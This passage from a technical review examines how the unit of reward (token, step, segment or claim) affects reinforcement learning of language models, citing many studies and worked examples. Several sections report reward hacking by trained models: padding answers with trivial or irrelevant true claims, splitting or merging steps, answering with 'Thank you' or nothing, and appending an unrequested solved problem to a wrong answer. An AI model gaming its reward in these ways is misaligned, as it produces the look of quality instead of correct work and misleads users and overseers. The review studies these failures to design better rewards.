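The gain almost disappears when the model can use many tokens. With segment credit, the model seems to have learned to reach the answer in fewer tokens more than to solve new problems. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

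Labelling a large dataset by sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that it took about 23,040 GPU hours to label nearly a million reasoning steps with eight continuations each, or around 83 seconds of GPU time per step.

GRPO already provides some of this credit. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that, under mild assumptions, when several answers in a group begin with the same words, GRPO updates those words as if they had received the average score of those answers. This is why the updates for the Lyon and Paris answers cancelled for the words before the city name. The segment boundaries are where the sampled answers diverge, and Sullivan and Koller found that shared beginnings were common in real training runs.

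But GRPO compares each average with the average for the whole group, not with the value just before the segment. If enough answers shared each part of the Maupassant example, its three sentences would get −0.50, −0.55 and −0.80 before scaling. The second sentence is harmless, but it would also be penalized for the opening.

### Is credit for a step less arbitrary than credit for a token?

*Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) argues that reasoning steps are a better unit for credit than tokens, partly because token credit depends on how the text is tokenised. A tokeniser might split "indivisible" into two tokens or four, and each split divides the credit differently. The credit for the whole step stays the same because it depends only on V at the step's start and end.

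This is correct, but it follows from the telescoping sum, which holds for any segment, even a stretch of 30 tokens that starts in the middle of one sentence and ends in the middle of another. The proof shows that credit doesn't depend on how one divides a step internally, but not that the step begins and ends in the right place.

To get those boundaries, He and Li asked models to organise their reasoning under numbered headings. Qwen3-1.7B did so in 99.6% of 1,024 solutions, but Gemma-4-E2B-it did so in only 75.4%. For the rest, a program looked for other headings, such as "Analysis" or "Conclusion", and kept the text as a single step if it found nothing reliable. The first two sentences about the tower would get −0.55 together if a model put them under one heading, but −0.50 and −0.05 if it put them under separate headings. Step credit therefore depends on the model's formatting much as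 token credit depends on the tokeniser, except that a model can change its headings from one answer to the next, while the tokeniser stays fixed during a training run.

Their statistical argument for steps is stronger. The number of continuations needed to tell whether a credit is positive or negative is proportional to 1/credit². If a step's credit is spread evenly over 20 tokens, each token has a twentieth of the effect and needs about 400 times as many continuations. There are 20 tokens to test, so testing them all takes about 8,000 times as many continuations as testing the step. He and Li acknowledge that credit is rarely spread so evenly. A single word like "Lyon" may carry nearly all of it, but one would still have to find that word.

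Even for whole steps, the effects are small. He and Li estimated the credit of 30,000 steps, using 128 continuations at each point:

| Final answer | Average credit | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.032 | 51.6% | 15.9% | 32.6% |
| Wrong | −0.021 | 30.2% | 26.8% | 43.0% |

Many of the individual signs are probably noise, because the standard error for one step can be as high as 0.06, which is larger than either average. We therefore can't conclude that 30% of the steps in failed solutions were helpful. The averages are much more reliable because they cover thousands of steps.

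### Human labels against sampled ones

Several studies compare sampled labels with human judgements of reasoning steps. Most turn V into a yes-or-no label by calling a step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. This rule discards most of the information about causes. In the Maupassant example, it would accept the opening, because 30% of continuations still succeed, and reject only the fake remark, as an annotator would.

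*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 steps from PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled maths solutions. Some steps that people had marked wrong still led to correct answers, since a model can correct a mistake in a later step. Some correct steps reduced the chance of success, which Sun and colleagues attributed to unconventional reasoning. Evidently, a correct approach can be a bad choice for a model that is unlikely to complete it.

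Sun and colleagues suggest calling a step wrong if the chance of success after it is no more than half the chance at the start. The opening about the tower lowers that chance from 0.80 to 0.30, a ratio of 0.375, so this rule would reject it. They found that their rule separated human-labelled correct and incorrect steps better than the usual one. But a stricter cutoff is also more likely to get a true statement labelled "wrong" because of what the model tends to write next.

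*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the first errors located by sampling with those identified by people in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions. With eight continuations sampled per step, the sampled labels were wrong for 56.2% of solutions when one model wrote the continuations and 51.8% when another did. On questions that were hard for the model, it often failed even when continuing from a correct step, so sampling placed the error too early. Sampling placed it too late when the model repaired a mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also warns that sampled labels are highly sensitive to the model that writes the continuations.

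Ding and colleagues reduced the disagreement to 19.1% and 29.4%, partly by adjusting the labels for the model's ability and partly by keeping only questions that the model usually answers correctly. This filtering leaves out harder questions, where feedback may be most useful.

Some disagreements are not sampling errors, because a correct step can still make failure more likely. These disagreements would remain even with unlimited samples and a perfect estimate of V.

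*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* shows what difference the labels make to a reward model. The researchers trained the same model on three kinds of step label, then tested whether it could find the first wrong step and whether it could pick the best of eight solutions:

| Source of labels | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Picking a solution (accuracy) |
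|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The ranking reverses, which fits the idea that human labels describe the text itself while sampled labels estimate its chance of leading to a correct answer. The differences in the last column are small, though, and choosing the most common answer among the eight did better than all three, at 66.2%. The human labels also covered a different, smaller set of solutions (264,000 against 860,000). The AI judge and the sampling method labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is fairer, and the judge was better at locating errors. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of cases.

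### What a mark offers that a value estimate doesn't

Human marks can catch faults that don't affect the result. On ProcessBench solutions that contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, a reward model trained on human labels identified the wrong step 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for the same model trained on an older set of sampled labels. Sampling measures a step's credit by its effect on the expected score, so even without noise it would assign zero credit to a mistake that leaves that score unchanged.

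Marks are also better for mistakes the model makes confidently. If it writes "Lyon" with probability 0.99, the credit for that token can't be worse than −0.01, since the model would almost always have written it anyway. An annotator who knows where the Eiffel Tower is can still mark it as wrong. If the model never tries "Paris", though, a penalty alone may not help much, and a correction would be more useful.

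The other advantage is that marks don't need an automatic final score. Maths problems have reference answers, so a program can check millions of continuations. For the question about Parisians, estimating V from nine continuations at the start and nine after each of the first two sentences would mean fact-checking 27 more answers. A reward model could do the checking, but its mistakes would affect every credit.

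However, value estimates can identify a sentence that no careful reader would object to, like the opening about a famous remark. They also reflect changes in the model. If it later learns the quotations properly, new samples will show that the opening has become harmless, while old highlights will stay the same.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains on two labels for each step instead of choosing between them. An AI judge labels whether the step is correct, and sampled continuations provide a label for the chance of reaching the right answer.

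PPO can also combine the two if its value model is good. If an annotator marks the fake remark, a well-trained value model would already predict the penalty after the opening, so much of the blame would fall on the opening. The annotator would only have to find the fault, not its cause. Guo and colleagues doubt that value models are accurate enough for this, because prompts vary so much and each one supplies only a few answers to learn from. They therefore sampled continuations instead, which works well for maths but is much harder when a person has to judge each answer.

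## How can the number of units distort the reward?

When the credit for a step is the change in the expected final score, splitting the step in two doesn't change the total credit. Many training systems instead label each unit separately and combine the labels, for example by taking their sum, mean or minimum. With some of these rules, a model can get a higher reward by changing how many units it writes, without fixing any mistakes.

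Suppose each of the five claims in the Eiffel Tower answer scores +1 if true and −1 if false. The sum is 3, the mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. Now suppose the model adds five claims that nobody would dispute or want to read, such as "The Eiffel Tower is a tower" and "Lyon is a city".

| Version of the answer | Sum | Mean | Share correct | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | 0.6 | 80% | −1 |
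| Five trivial true claims added | 8 | 0.8 | 90% | −1 |
| Each true claim split in two | 7 | 0.78 | 89% | −1 |
| "Lyon" corrected to "Paris" | 5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Everything deleted except the height | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If the reward is the sum of the unit scores, adding trivia earns five points and correcting the mistake earns only two. The mean rewards the correction more than the trivia, but it still rewards trivia. Adding trivia doesn't change the minimum. However, both the mean and the minimum give full marks to an answer that states only the tower's height.

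If a true claim scores +1 and a false one −1, adding a claim that is true with probability p changes the sum of the scores by 2p − 1 on average. When the reward is the sum, adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward whenever the claim is more likely to be true than false. When the reward is the mean, the new claim must be more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. Adding a claim can never raise the minimum score.

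The bias in the table comes from the aggregation rule. Every label is correct, so a better fact-checker wouldn't remove the bias. If a verifier wrongly accepts "Lyon", however, the label is wrong, and changing the rule won't correct it. Some failures that researchers have seen in training involve both wrong labels and a biased rule.

### Splitting steps

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 maths problems. A separate reward model judged each step as correct or incorrect, then gave a verdict y on the whole solution (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). In one version, a solution with k correct steps out of n received

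0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × y.

The average number of steps and the reward both rose throughout training, but this version had the lowest test accuracy of the four that the researchers compared. They show the same problem solved in 19 steps and then, later in training, in 39. The later solution takes nine steps to convert two numbers to base 10, up from about two.

Both solutions reach the right answer, but the longer one contains a mistake. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16, then discards it two steps later. If the reward model detects the mistake, the reward falls by 0.4/39 = 0.010. In a solution with 19 steps, it would have fallen by 0.021. Splitting steps raises the reward more when an early mistake makes every later step wrong. Ten correct steps followed by nine wrong ones receive 0.21 from the first term, and splitting the ten correct steps into thirty raises this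 to 0.31.

These amounts are small compared with the 0.6 for a correct verdict, but they can still have a large effect because the researchers used a version of GRPO that divides each solution's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If all 16 solutions in a group fail, their rewards differ only because of their shares of correct steps, and the division turns even a tiny difference into a full-sized advantage. Splitting steps may therefore increase a solution's advantage most on problems that the model can't solve.

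Rewards for factual accuracy can use the same kind of average. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) adds the mean score of a response's reasoning sentences to a reward for the final answer. A sentence scores +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if it is neutral, like "Wait". Two false sentences have a mean of −1, but adding two neutral ones raises it to −0.5. Li and Ng partly guard against this by reversing the training signal for a false sentence when the response as a whole is rewarded. The neutral sentences in that response would still be rewarded.

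### Merging steps

Another version of the reward in *ScalePRM* had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its entire solution into one step. This version scored each step +1 or −1 and divided that score by the number of steps in the solution. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1, while each correct step in a solution with many steps earns only a fraction.

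That can't be the whole explanation, because 19 rewards of 1/19 also add up to 1. The rest seems to come from the way the system normalises these rewards. It subtracts the average step reward b, taken over all steps in the group, from each step's reward and then adds up the results. Before scaling, a fully correct solution with K steps gets a total of

1 − K × b.

Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and the other with 19. Their 20 steps have a total reward of 2, so b = 0.1. The short solution gets +0.9 and the long one gets −0.9, although they are equally correct.

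Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found the same bias in their training method, PURE. One version subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from the reward for each step. Solutions with more steps therefore lost more reward, and the model eventually wrote one step with a huge number of tokens. If the average step reward had been negative, the same formula would have favoured extra steps. They fixed this by using a baseline that doesn't depend on how many steps the solution has.

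### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues also tested the standard way of adding up step rewards, which credits each step with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training.

One incorrect solution shows how this can happen. It has three planning steps, with credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, followed by six working steps, all with negative credit. Training on this solution makes the planning more likely and the working less likely, and the model learned to plan and then stop.

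The wrong solution received a total score of +2.54 because a few easy steps outweighed the incorrect ones in the sum. The labels weren't the main problem, since the reward model had reasonably given the incorrect steps negative scores.

### True but irrelevant claims

A model that writes about facts can pad its answers with true statements that have little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, noticed this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward based on claims. If an answer makes T claims and a verifier finds support for F of them, the reward is

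F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are correct, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. The researchers trained the model with different combinations:

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
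|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share correct | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share correct and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share correct and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained for accuracy and detail had the highest share of supported claims, but a judge model rated its answers lowest. The answers included general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then giving a long list of facts about immigration law.

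The first term also gives a small bonus for length. At 80% accuracy, an answer with five claims gets 4/6 = 0.67 and one with ten gets 8/11 = 0.73. Amatya, Setty and colleagues point this out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), a reproduction of five training methods. They found that a biography's reward rose with its number of true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler. Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model they trained with this reward.

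However, the reproduction doesn't establish that the reward caused the filler. Among the methods that produced long answers, this one had filler in the smallest share of biographies (36%, against up to 46% for the others). The model also made slightly fewer claims per biography than the untrained one (25.4 against 27.6). Results from a second set of prompts are more worrying, because this model's accuracy fell by 15 points when the researchers stopped counting irrelevant claims as correct, compared with 11 to 13 for the untrained model and the other methods with long answers. But the researchers trained the model for only a tenth of the original length, which may have been too short for the full effect to appear. The comparison of reward terms by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues is better evidence that a model will use this loophole.

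### Remedies that still count units

A fixed charge makes each claim cost something. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, use one in a system where the model lists its own claims and so directly controls how many there are. A claim's score z is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the reward is the sum of z − ε over all claims. They set ε to 0.6, so a correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one costs 0.6. The charge has this effect on the Eiffel Tower answer:

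| Charge per claim | As written | Five trivial claims added | "Paris" instead of "Lyon" | Only the height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If a correct claim scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, even a wild guess can't lower the reward. Deducting 0.6 for every claim means that a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. This is only a little stricter than scoring claims +1 or −1, which is equivalent to deducting 0.5 per claim and doubling the result. Adding trivial claims that are almost certainly correct still raises the reward.

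A penalty of 1 per claim removes any gain from padding, but it also means that a list of perfect claims earns no more than an empty list. Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model conservative and that it covered fewer of the expected facts. The size of the penalty therefore sets how confident the model should be before adding a claim, but the penalty applies equally to useful and useless claims. The system uses separate checks for usefulness, and an answer that fails the relevance check gets −1.

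The training stage that used this reward raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks. Most of the system's improvement came from earlier stages, so its overall results are weak evidence that the penalty helps.

A step penalty works in much the same way. Rahman and colleagues associate both splitting and merging with versions of their reward that had no such penalty, but it is hard to choose one penalty that suits every solution. If one of 19 steps is wrong, splitting the correct steps to bring the total to 39 raises the reward by about 0.0005 per extra step. In the example where an early mistake spoils the last nine steps, splitting raises it by about 0.005 per extra step. A penalty large enough to offset the second gain is roughly ten times what the first case requires, and it also applies to steps that a hard problem needs. Penalising extra steps would also increase the incentive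 to merge them, so a reward that favours single-step solutions would need a different correction.

Relevance filters remove irrelevant claims, such as facts about immigration law in a biography of Leon Wildes, before the system calculates the score. But a relevant claim that the model splits in two still counts twice. Filters also make mistakes. Two of the researchers behind the 2026 reproduction checked a sample of claims by hand and found that the filter was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A training reward that used this filter could therefore discourage useful details nearly as often as filler.

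Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had a judge compare whole answers, which avoids having to decide whether each claim is relevant. This raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered the share of supported claims by less than two points. But the number of claims still affects the other terms in the reward, and when the researchers gave more weight to detail, the win rate fell below 50% again.

### Remedies that don't count units

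PURE avoids adding up step rewards by using the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get zero. To fit this into ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's reward by a weight:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T).

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and T controls how much weight goes to the lowest rewards. When T is small, the step with the lowest reward gets nearly all the weight, so the weighted sum almost equals that reward.

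A large value of T brings back the incentive to add units. With T = 1, the five claims in the Eiffel Tower answer have a weighted sum of −0.30, and adding five trivial claims raises it to +0.10. With T = 0.1, which the researchers used in training, both versions get −1.

Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 updates. The model averaged 48.3 on the five benchmarks, the same as a model trained only by checking final answers. (The paper reports 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy as that model in about 30% of the training steps, so the step rewards seemed to speed up learning. However, a solution with one bad step can score as low as a solution with ten equally bad ones, so correcting nine of the ten doesn't raise the score.

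Judging the whole answer at once avoids dividing it into claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. With perfect labels, this reward would equal the minimum over all the claims, so rewording the answer as more or fewer claims would not change it.

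They compared this with a reward equal to the share of supported claims, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3:

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| One verdict | 37.5% | 53.9% |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the overall quality of answers. The model trained on the share of supported claims lost 12.5 points on it, apparently because it had learned to write superficial answers. The model trained on single verdicts removed mostly false claims from its biographies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (from 8.8 to 8.6).

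A reward with only two values can still be distorted. The researchers also tried giving a reward of 1 to any answer with at least half its claims supported, and this reward was still sensitive to writing style. A model could also make a failing answer pass by adding trivial claims. If two of an answer's five claims are supported, it fails, but with two trivial supported claims added, four out of seven are supported and it passes.

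The single verdict is biased towards short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with ten passes 35% of the time. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the model began to write very short, uninformative answers. A stronger penalty prevented this. The verdict also misses invented details that the documents neither support nor contradict.

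A later comparison found less of an advantage for single verdicts. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with both rewards and measured a combination of accuracy and the number of correct claims:

| Model | Before training | Share of claims | One verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
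| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Neither reward is consistently better here, but this test may overrate the share-of-claims reward because it extracts and checks claims the same way that reward does, and true filler can raise the score. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers were pleasant or useful to read, where the single verdict had its clearest advantage in the earlier study.

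Rewarding each step for the change in the expected final score also removes the incentive to split steps. But if the final score is the share of correct claims, a model can still raise it by adding trivial correct claims. Subtracting an average from each step's reward would also bring back the bias towards fewer steps. These rewards need a final score that doesn't depend on counting units, and they need extra sampling or a value model to estimate that score at each step.

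### When the labels are wrong

Using the minimum didn't protect PURE from bad labels. After about 270 updates, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the design of the reward model. The minimum probably contributed, since the safest way to get a high minimum is to write a single step with nothing wrong in it.

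To reduce the problem, they supplied correct final answers for about 10% of the training problems and added a reward for matching them. This kept training stable and raised the average benchmark score to 53.3, though nearly all of that gain came from one of the five benchmarks. The final answers help because they don't depend on the reward model's judgement.

Single verdicts can fail in a similar way. In one run by Rahman and colleagues, the model got a problem about walking speed wrong, then added a matrix multiplication nobody had asked for and solved it correctly. The reward model gave the whole response full marks. As such responses became more common, test accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it, and training on the verdict alone was then stable.

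The effects of the rule and the labels are harder to separate in another version of their reward. A correct step keeps the solution's advantage only if the solution did better than average, and an incorrect step keeps it only if the solution did worse. All other steps get zero. This rule doesn't average over steps, so longer solutions don't obviously benefit. The number of steps still grew throughout training, because the reward model judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps as incorrect. Under this rule, a failed solution with no steps marked incorrect receives no penalty.

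This version nevertheless had the best test accuracy, apparently after the researchers added a step penalty. It averaged 44.0% on three maths tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, so three more correct answers on those two could produce a gap of that size.

A team that sees the number of units rising could have people relabel some of the longer solutions. If the reward model's labels are mostly right, the aggregation rule is the more likely cause. If it missed many errors, the reward model needs work first. Rahman and colleagues checked 788 steps by hand and agreed with 89% of the labels they used to train their reward model. But the steps came from solutions a different model wrote before this training began, so the check couldn't measure how well the reward model would judge the much longer solutions that appeared later.

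## Do finer units help a model learn?

Finer feedback can give a model more information, because people make more judgements about each answer. It can also attach the same information more closely to the words it concerns. In the theory of segment feedback, the extra judgements can speed up learning enormously or hardly at all, depending on the kind of label. Most experiments with language models change only where the information is attached. The gains are often modest, and it is seldom clear that the finer unit caused them.

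### Learning from labelled segments

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study a learner that acts for H steps per episode. They divide each episode into m segments of equal length, and the learner gets one label per segment. For a language model, an episode would be one answer and a step would be one token. Each step has a hidden reward between −r_max and r_max, and a segment's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards.

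They measure learning by regret, the total reward that the learner loses by not using the best policy from the start. (A policy is a rule for choosing each step.) If V* is the expected reward per episode under the best policy, and Vₖ is the expected reward under the learner's policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

regret = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K).

A learner that earns 5 per episode when the best policy earns 8 has a regret of 300 after 100 episodes.

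The effect of m depends on the kind of label. A yes-or-no label, such as a thumbs up or down, is "yes" with probability σ(segment reward), where σ is the function used in the reward model's loss. A noisy-total label is the segment's reward plus a random error for each step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the analysis to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. This suits text better than the original version, which learns a separate reward for every situation, because long texts almost never repeat exactly. They prove that with yes-or-no labels, every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least a constant times

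exp(H·r_max / 2m) · d · √(Km),

if r_max is at least 1/2 and K is large enough. With noisy totals, the equivalent limit is d·√(HK), which doesn't contain m. One of their algorithms comes close to that limit, with m appearing only inside a logarithm. Both limits assume that the learner knows what each action leads to, which is true of text, since a new token simply joins the text so far.

Suppose H·r_max = 8, for example because an episode has 16 steps worth up to 0.5 each. The yes-or-no limit then varies with the number of segments as follows:

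| Segments (m) | Largest segment reward | exp(H·r_max/2m)·√m | Same, for a fixed number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 20.5 |

Going from one segment to four cuts the limit by a factor of ten because σ is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose one policy earns 8 per episode and another earns 7. With one label per episode, the better policy gets a "no" about once in 3,000 episodes and the worse one about once in 1,100, so the learner sees almost only "yes" for both. With eight segments, the policies earn 1 and 0.875 per segment and get a "yes" 73.1% and 70.6% of the time. For the gap to reach two standard errors, the learner needs about 15,000 episodes of each policy with one label per episode, but only about 320 with eight. Castilho's translators were in a similarly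 flat region, since they found an error in every document.

Splitting into more segments eventually stops helping. When a segment's reward is close to zero, a "yes" is barely more likely than a "no" under any policy, and 16 nearly random labels can contain less information than eight slightly better ones. But the limit leaves out constant factors, so the differences between four, eight and 16 segments are too small to interpret.

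Noisy totals have no flat ends, and their errors shrink as the segments get shorter. Suppose an episode has H steps, one policy earns δ more than another at every step, and each step adds an independent error with variance 1. Over the whole episode, the difference is Hδ and the error variance is H, so the squared difference divided by the variance is Hδ². For one of m equal segments, this ratio is (Hδ/m)² / (H/m) = Hδ²/m, and the m segments together give Hδ², the same as the whole episode. Du and colleagues similarly explain that more segments provide more labels, but each label covers less of the episode, and the learner only needs to estimate the episode's total.

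These limits are expressed in terms of episodes, but annotators' time goes into labels. If the number of labels is fixed, more segments per episode means fewer episodes. The last column of the table shows how the average regret per episode varies in that case. Of the five choices, four segments gives the lowest regret. With noisy totals, one label per episode would be best. This calculation probably understates the value of segments, because it assumes that a segment takes as long to judge as a whole episode. The physicians who rated medical answers took only about twice as long to rate up to six sentences as to rate the whole answer.

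Simulations by Du and colleagues fit the overall pattern. They split 100-step episodes, with rewards of up to 0.5, into between one and 100 segments. As the number of segments rose, regret fell rapidly with yes-or-no labels but barely changed with noisy totals.

The simulations can't confirm the exact formula, though. For a single segment, Du and colleagues' version of the limit applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes, but they ran 30,000. Liu and colleagues simulated steps worth at most 0.1, outside the range their limit covers. The formula would have favoured two or three segments in that setting, yet they report that regret fell substantially as the number of segments rose. The theory is more useful as a warning about the flat ends than as a way to calculate the best m.

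### Where to cut

Liu and colleagues also let the lengths of the segments vary, again with yes-or-no labels. In the regret bound for their algorithm, a segment of length ℓ contributes

exp(ℓ·r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ·r_max),

so a single long segment can dominate. With H·r_max = 8 and two segments, equal halves contribute 113 in total. If one segment is three times as long as the other, the total is 415. The bound grows roughly with the square root of this total, so the uneven split makes it nearly twice as large. For any given number of segments, equal lengths give the lowest bound.

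This result applies to one algorithm under a standard analysis, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better method could gain from unequal segments. The bound also treats every step as equally able to affect the reward. In text, a few words often matter much more than the rest, so segments with equal influence on the reward could have very different lengths. *Segment Policy Optimization* found that cutting after a set number of uncertain tokens worked better than cutting at fixed lengths, which fits this idea.

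Segments of equal length are also awkward for annotators, because a cut can split a claim. Dividing the 25-word Eiffel Tower answer in half could put the cut just before "Lyon". The first half would then end with "stands in" and the second would begin "Lyon and is 330 metres tall", so neither would contain the full false claim.

### What people's labels do differently

The theory assumes that the learner knows exactly which steps a label covers. The any-overlap rule specifies those steps exactly, but they may not match what the annotator objected to.

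It also assumes that the probability of a "yes" is σ(segment reward) whether the segment has two tokens or 200, so cutting an episode into smaller pieces never makes the labeller less reliable. The physicians' labels did not fit this assumption, because the physicians agreed much less about the relevance of single sentences than about the relevance of whole answers. In the example with eight segments, if annotators mislabelled a random 20% of segments, the learner would need about three times as many labels to tell the two policies apart.

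People also don't necessarily add up good and bad points the way the formula does. An annotator asked "Does this sentence contain an error?" should say yes to the first sentence about the Eiffel Tower because "Lyon" is wrong, no matter how many other details are true.

In ordinary RLHF, σ applies to the difference between two answers' scores. Two answers to the same prompt from the same model often have similar scores, so the difference falls where σ is steep, even if both answers are long and very good. The exponential penalty for large units is therefore a stronger argument against rating a long answer with a thumbs up or down than against comparing two long answers.

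### More rewards from the same judgements

Yin and colleagues compared different units directly, but they inferred the scores for smaller units from choices between whole answers. Scoring an answer more finely in this way adds no human labels, so any benefit must come from how the reward model or PPO uses the existing ones.

Finer units could help PPO just by placing rewards closer to the relevant words, because a reward's effect fades over earlier tokens. With the typical settings that *Text2Grad* describes, only 36% of the effect is left 20 tokens back, unless the value model makes up the difference.

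Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3 mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model for each unit. They tested the results on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, whose AI judge compares each answer with a reference model's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate that corrects for length:

| Unit of reward | Win rate, corrected for length | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
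|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 |
| Entropy-based segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 |

Finer units were not consistently better. Sentence rewards had a higher raw win rate than whole-answer rewards, but they also produced the longest answers, and the advantage disappears after correcting for length. With 805 prompts, a win rate of about 30% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so whole answers, sentences and tokens are too close to rank. The lead of the entropy-based segments is more convincing, partly because it recurred with two other starting models. For a version of Phi-3.1 mini, the corrected win rates were 19.39% with whole answers, 22.48% with tokens and 26.19% with segments. For Llama 3 8B, they were 21.20%, 23.84% and 25.11%,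 so segments had only a small lead over tokens.

The "sentences" in the table were often only parts of sentences, because the program also cut at commas, colons and semicolons. It would divide the Eiffel Tower answer into four pieces of three to eight words. Yin and colleagues estimate that their better entropy cutoffs gave segments averaging about three to seven words. The two units may therefore have been similar in size, although their results differ by 5.5 points. If so, where the text was cut or how the rewards were processed mattered more than how fine the unit was.

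Processing had a very large effect. PPO is more stable when rewards are on a suitable scale, so developers usually subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. Segment rewards vary systematically over the course of an answer, and Yin and colleagues therefore estimate both numbers separately for each position. If p is the fraction of the answer completed, the mean is

mean(p) = a·log(p) + b,

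and the standard deviation has the same form. They kept the segments and changed only the normalisation:

| Normalisation of segment rewards | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| None | 19.64% |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.34% |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 20.30% |
| By position | 31.05% |

The first three versions scored about the same as the starting model and well below whole-answer training. Normalisation therefore mattered at least as much as the unit. It changed the win rate by 11 to 14 points here, while the choice of unit changed it by at most 5.5. All three also produced longer answers than the version normalised by position.

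Results also depended on how each segment's reward was distributed among its tokens. Splitting it evenly gave the 31.05% in the table, while giving it all to one token gave 25.98% and repeating the full reward at every token gave 26.34%. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, giving it all to one token did best, with a win rate of 39.1% against 34.0% for the even split. The answers from one-token training were also longer, and the Arena-Hard figures don't correct for length.

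One comparison nearly isolates the effect of how the reward is delivered. Yin and colleagues averaged the segment reward model's scores and gave PPO the average as a single reward for the answer. The corrected win rate was 27.15%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model, compared with 31.05% when PPO received the scores segment by segment. Both runs used the same labels and reward model, so the benefit seems to come mostly from denser delivery, though a single reward also needs different normalisation. Sentence-by-sentence rewards also did better than a single score in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment.

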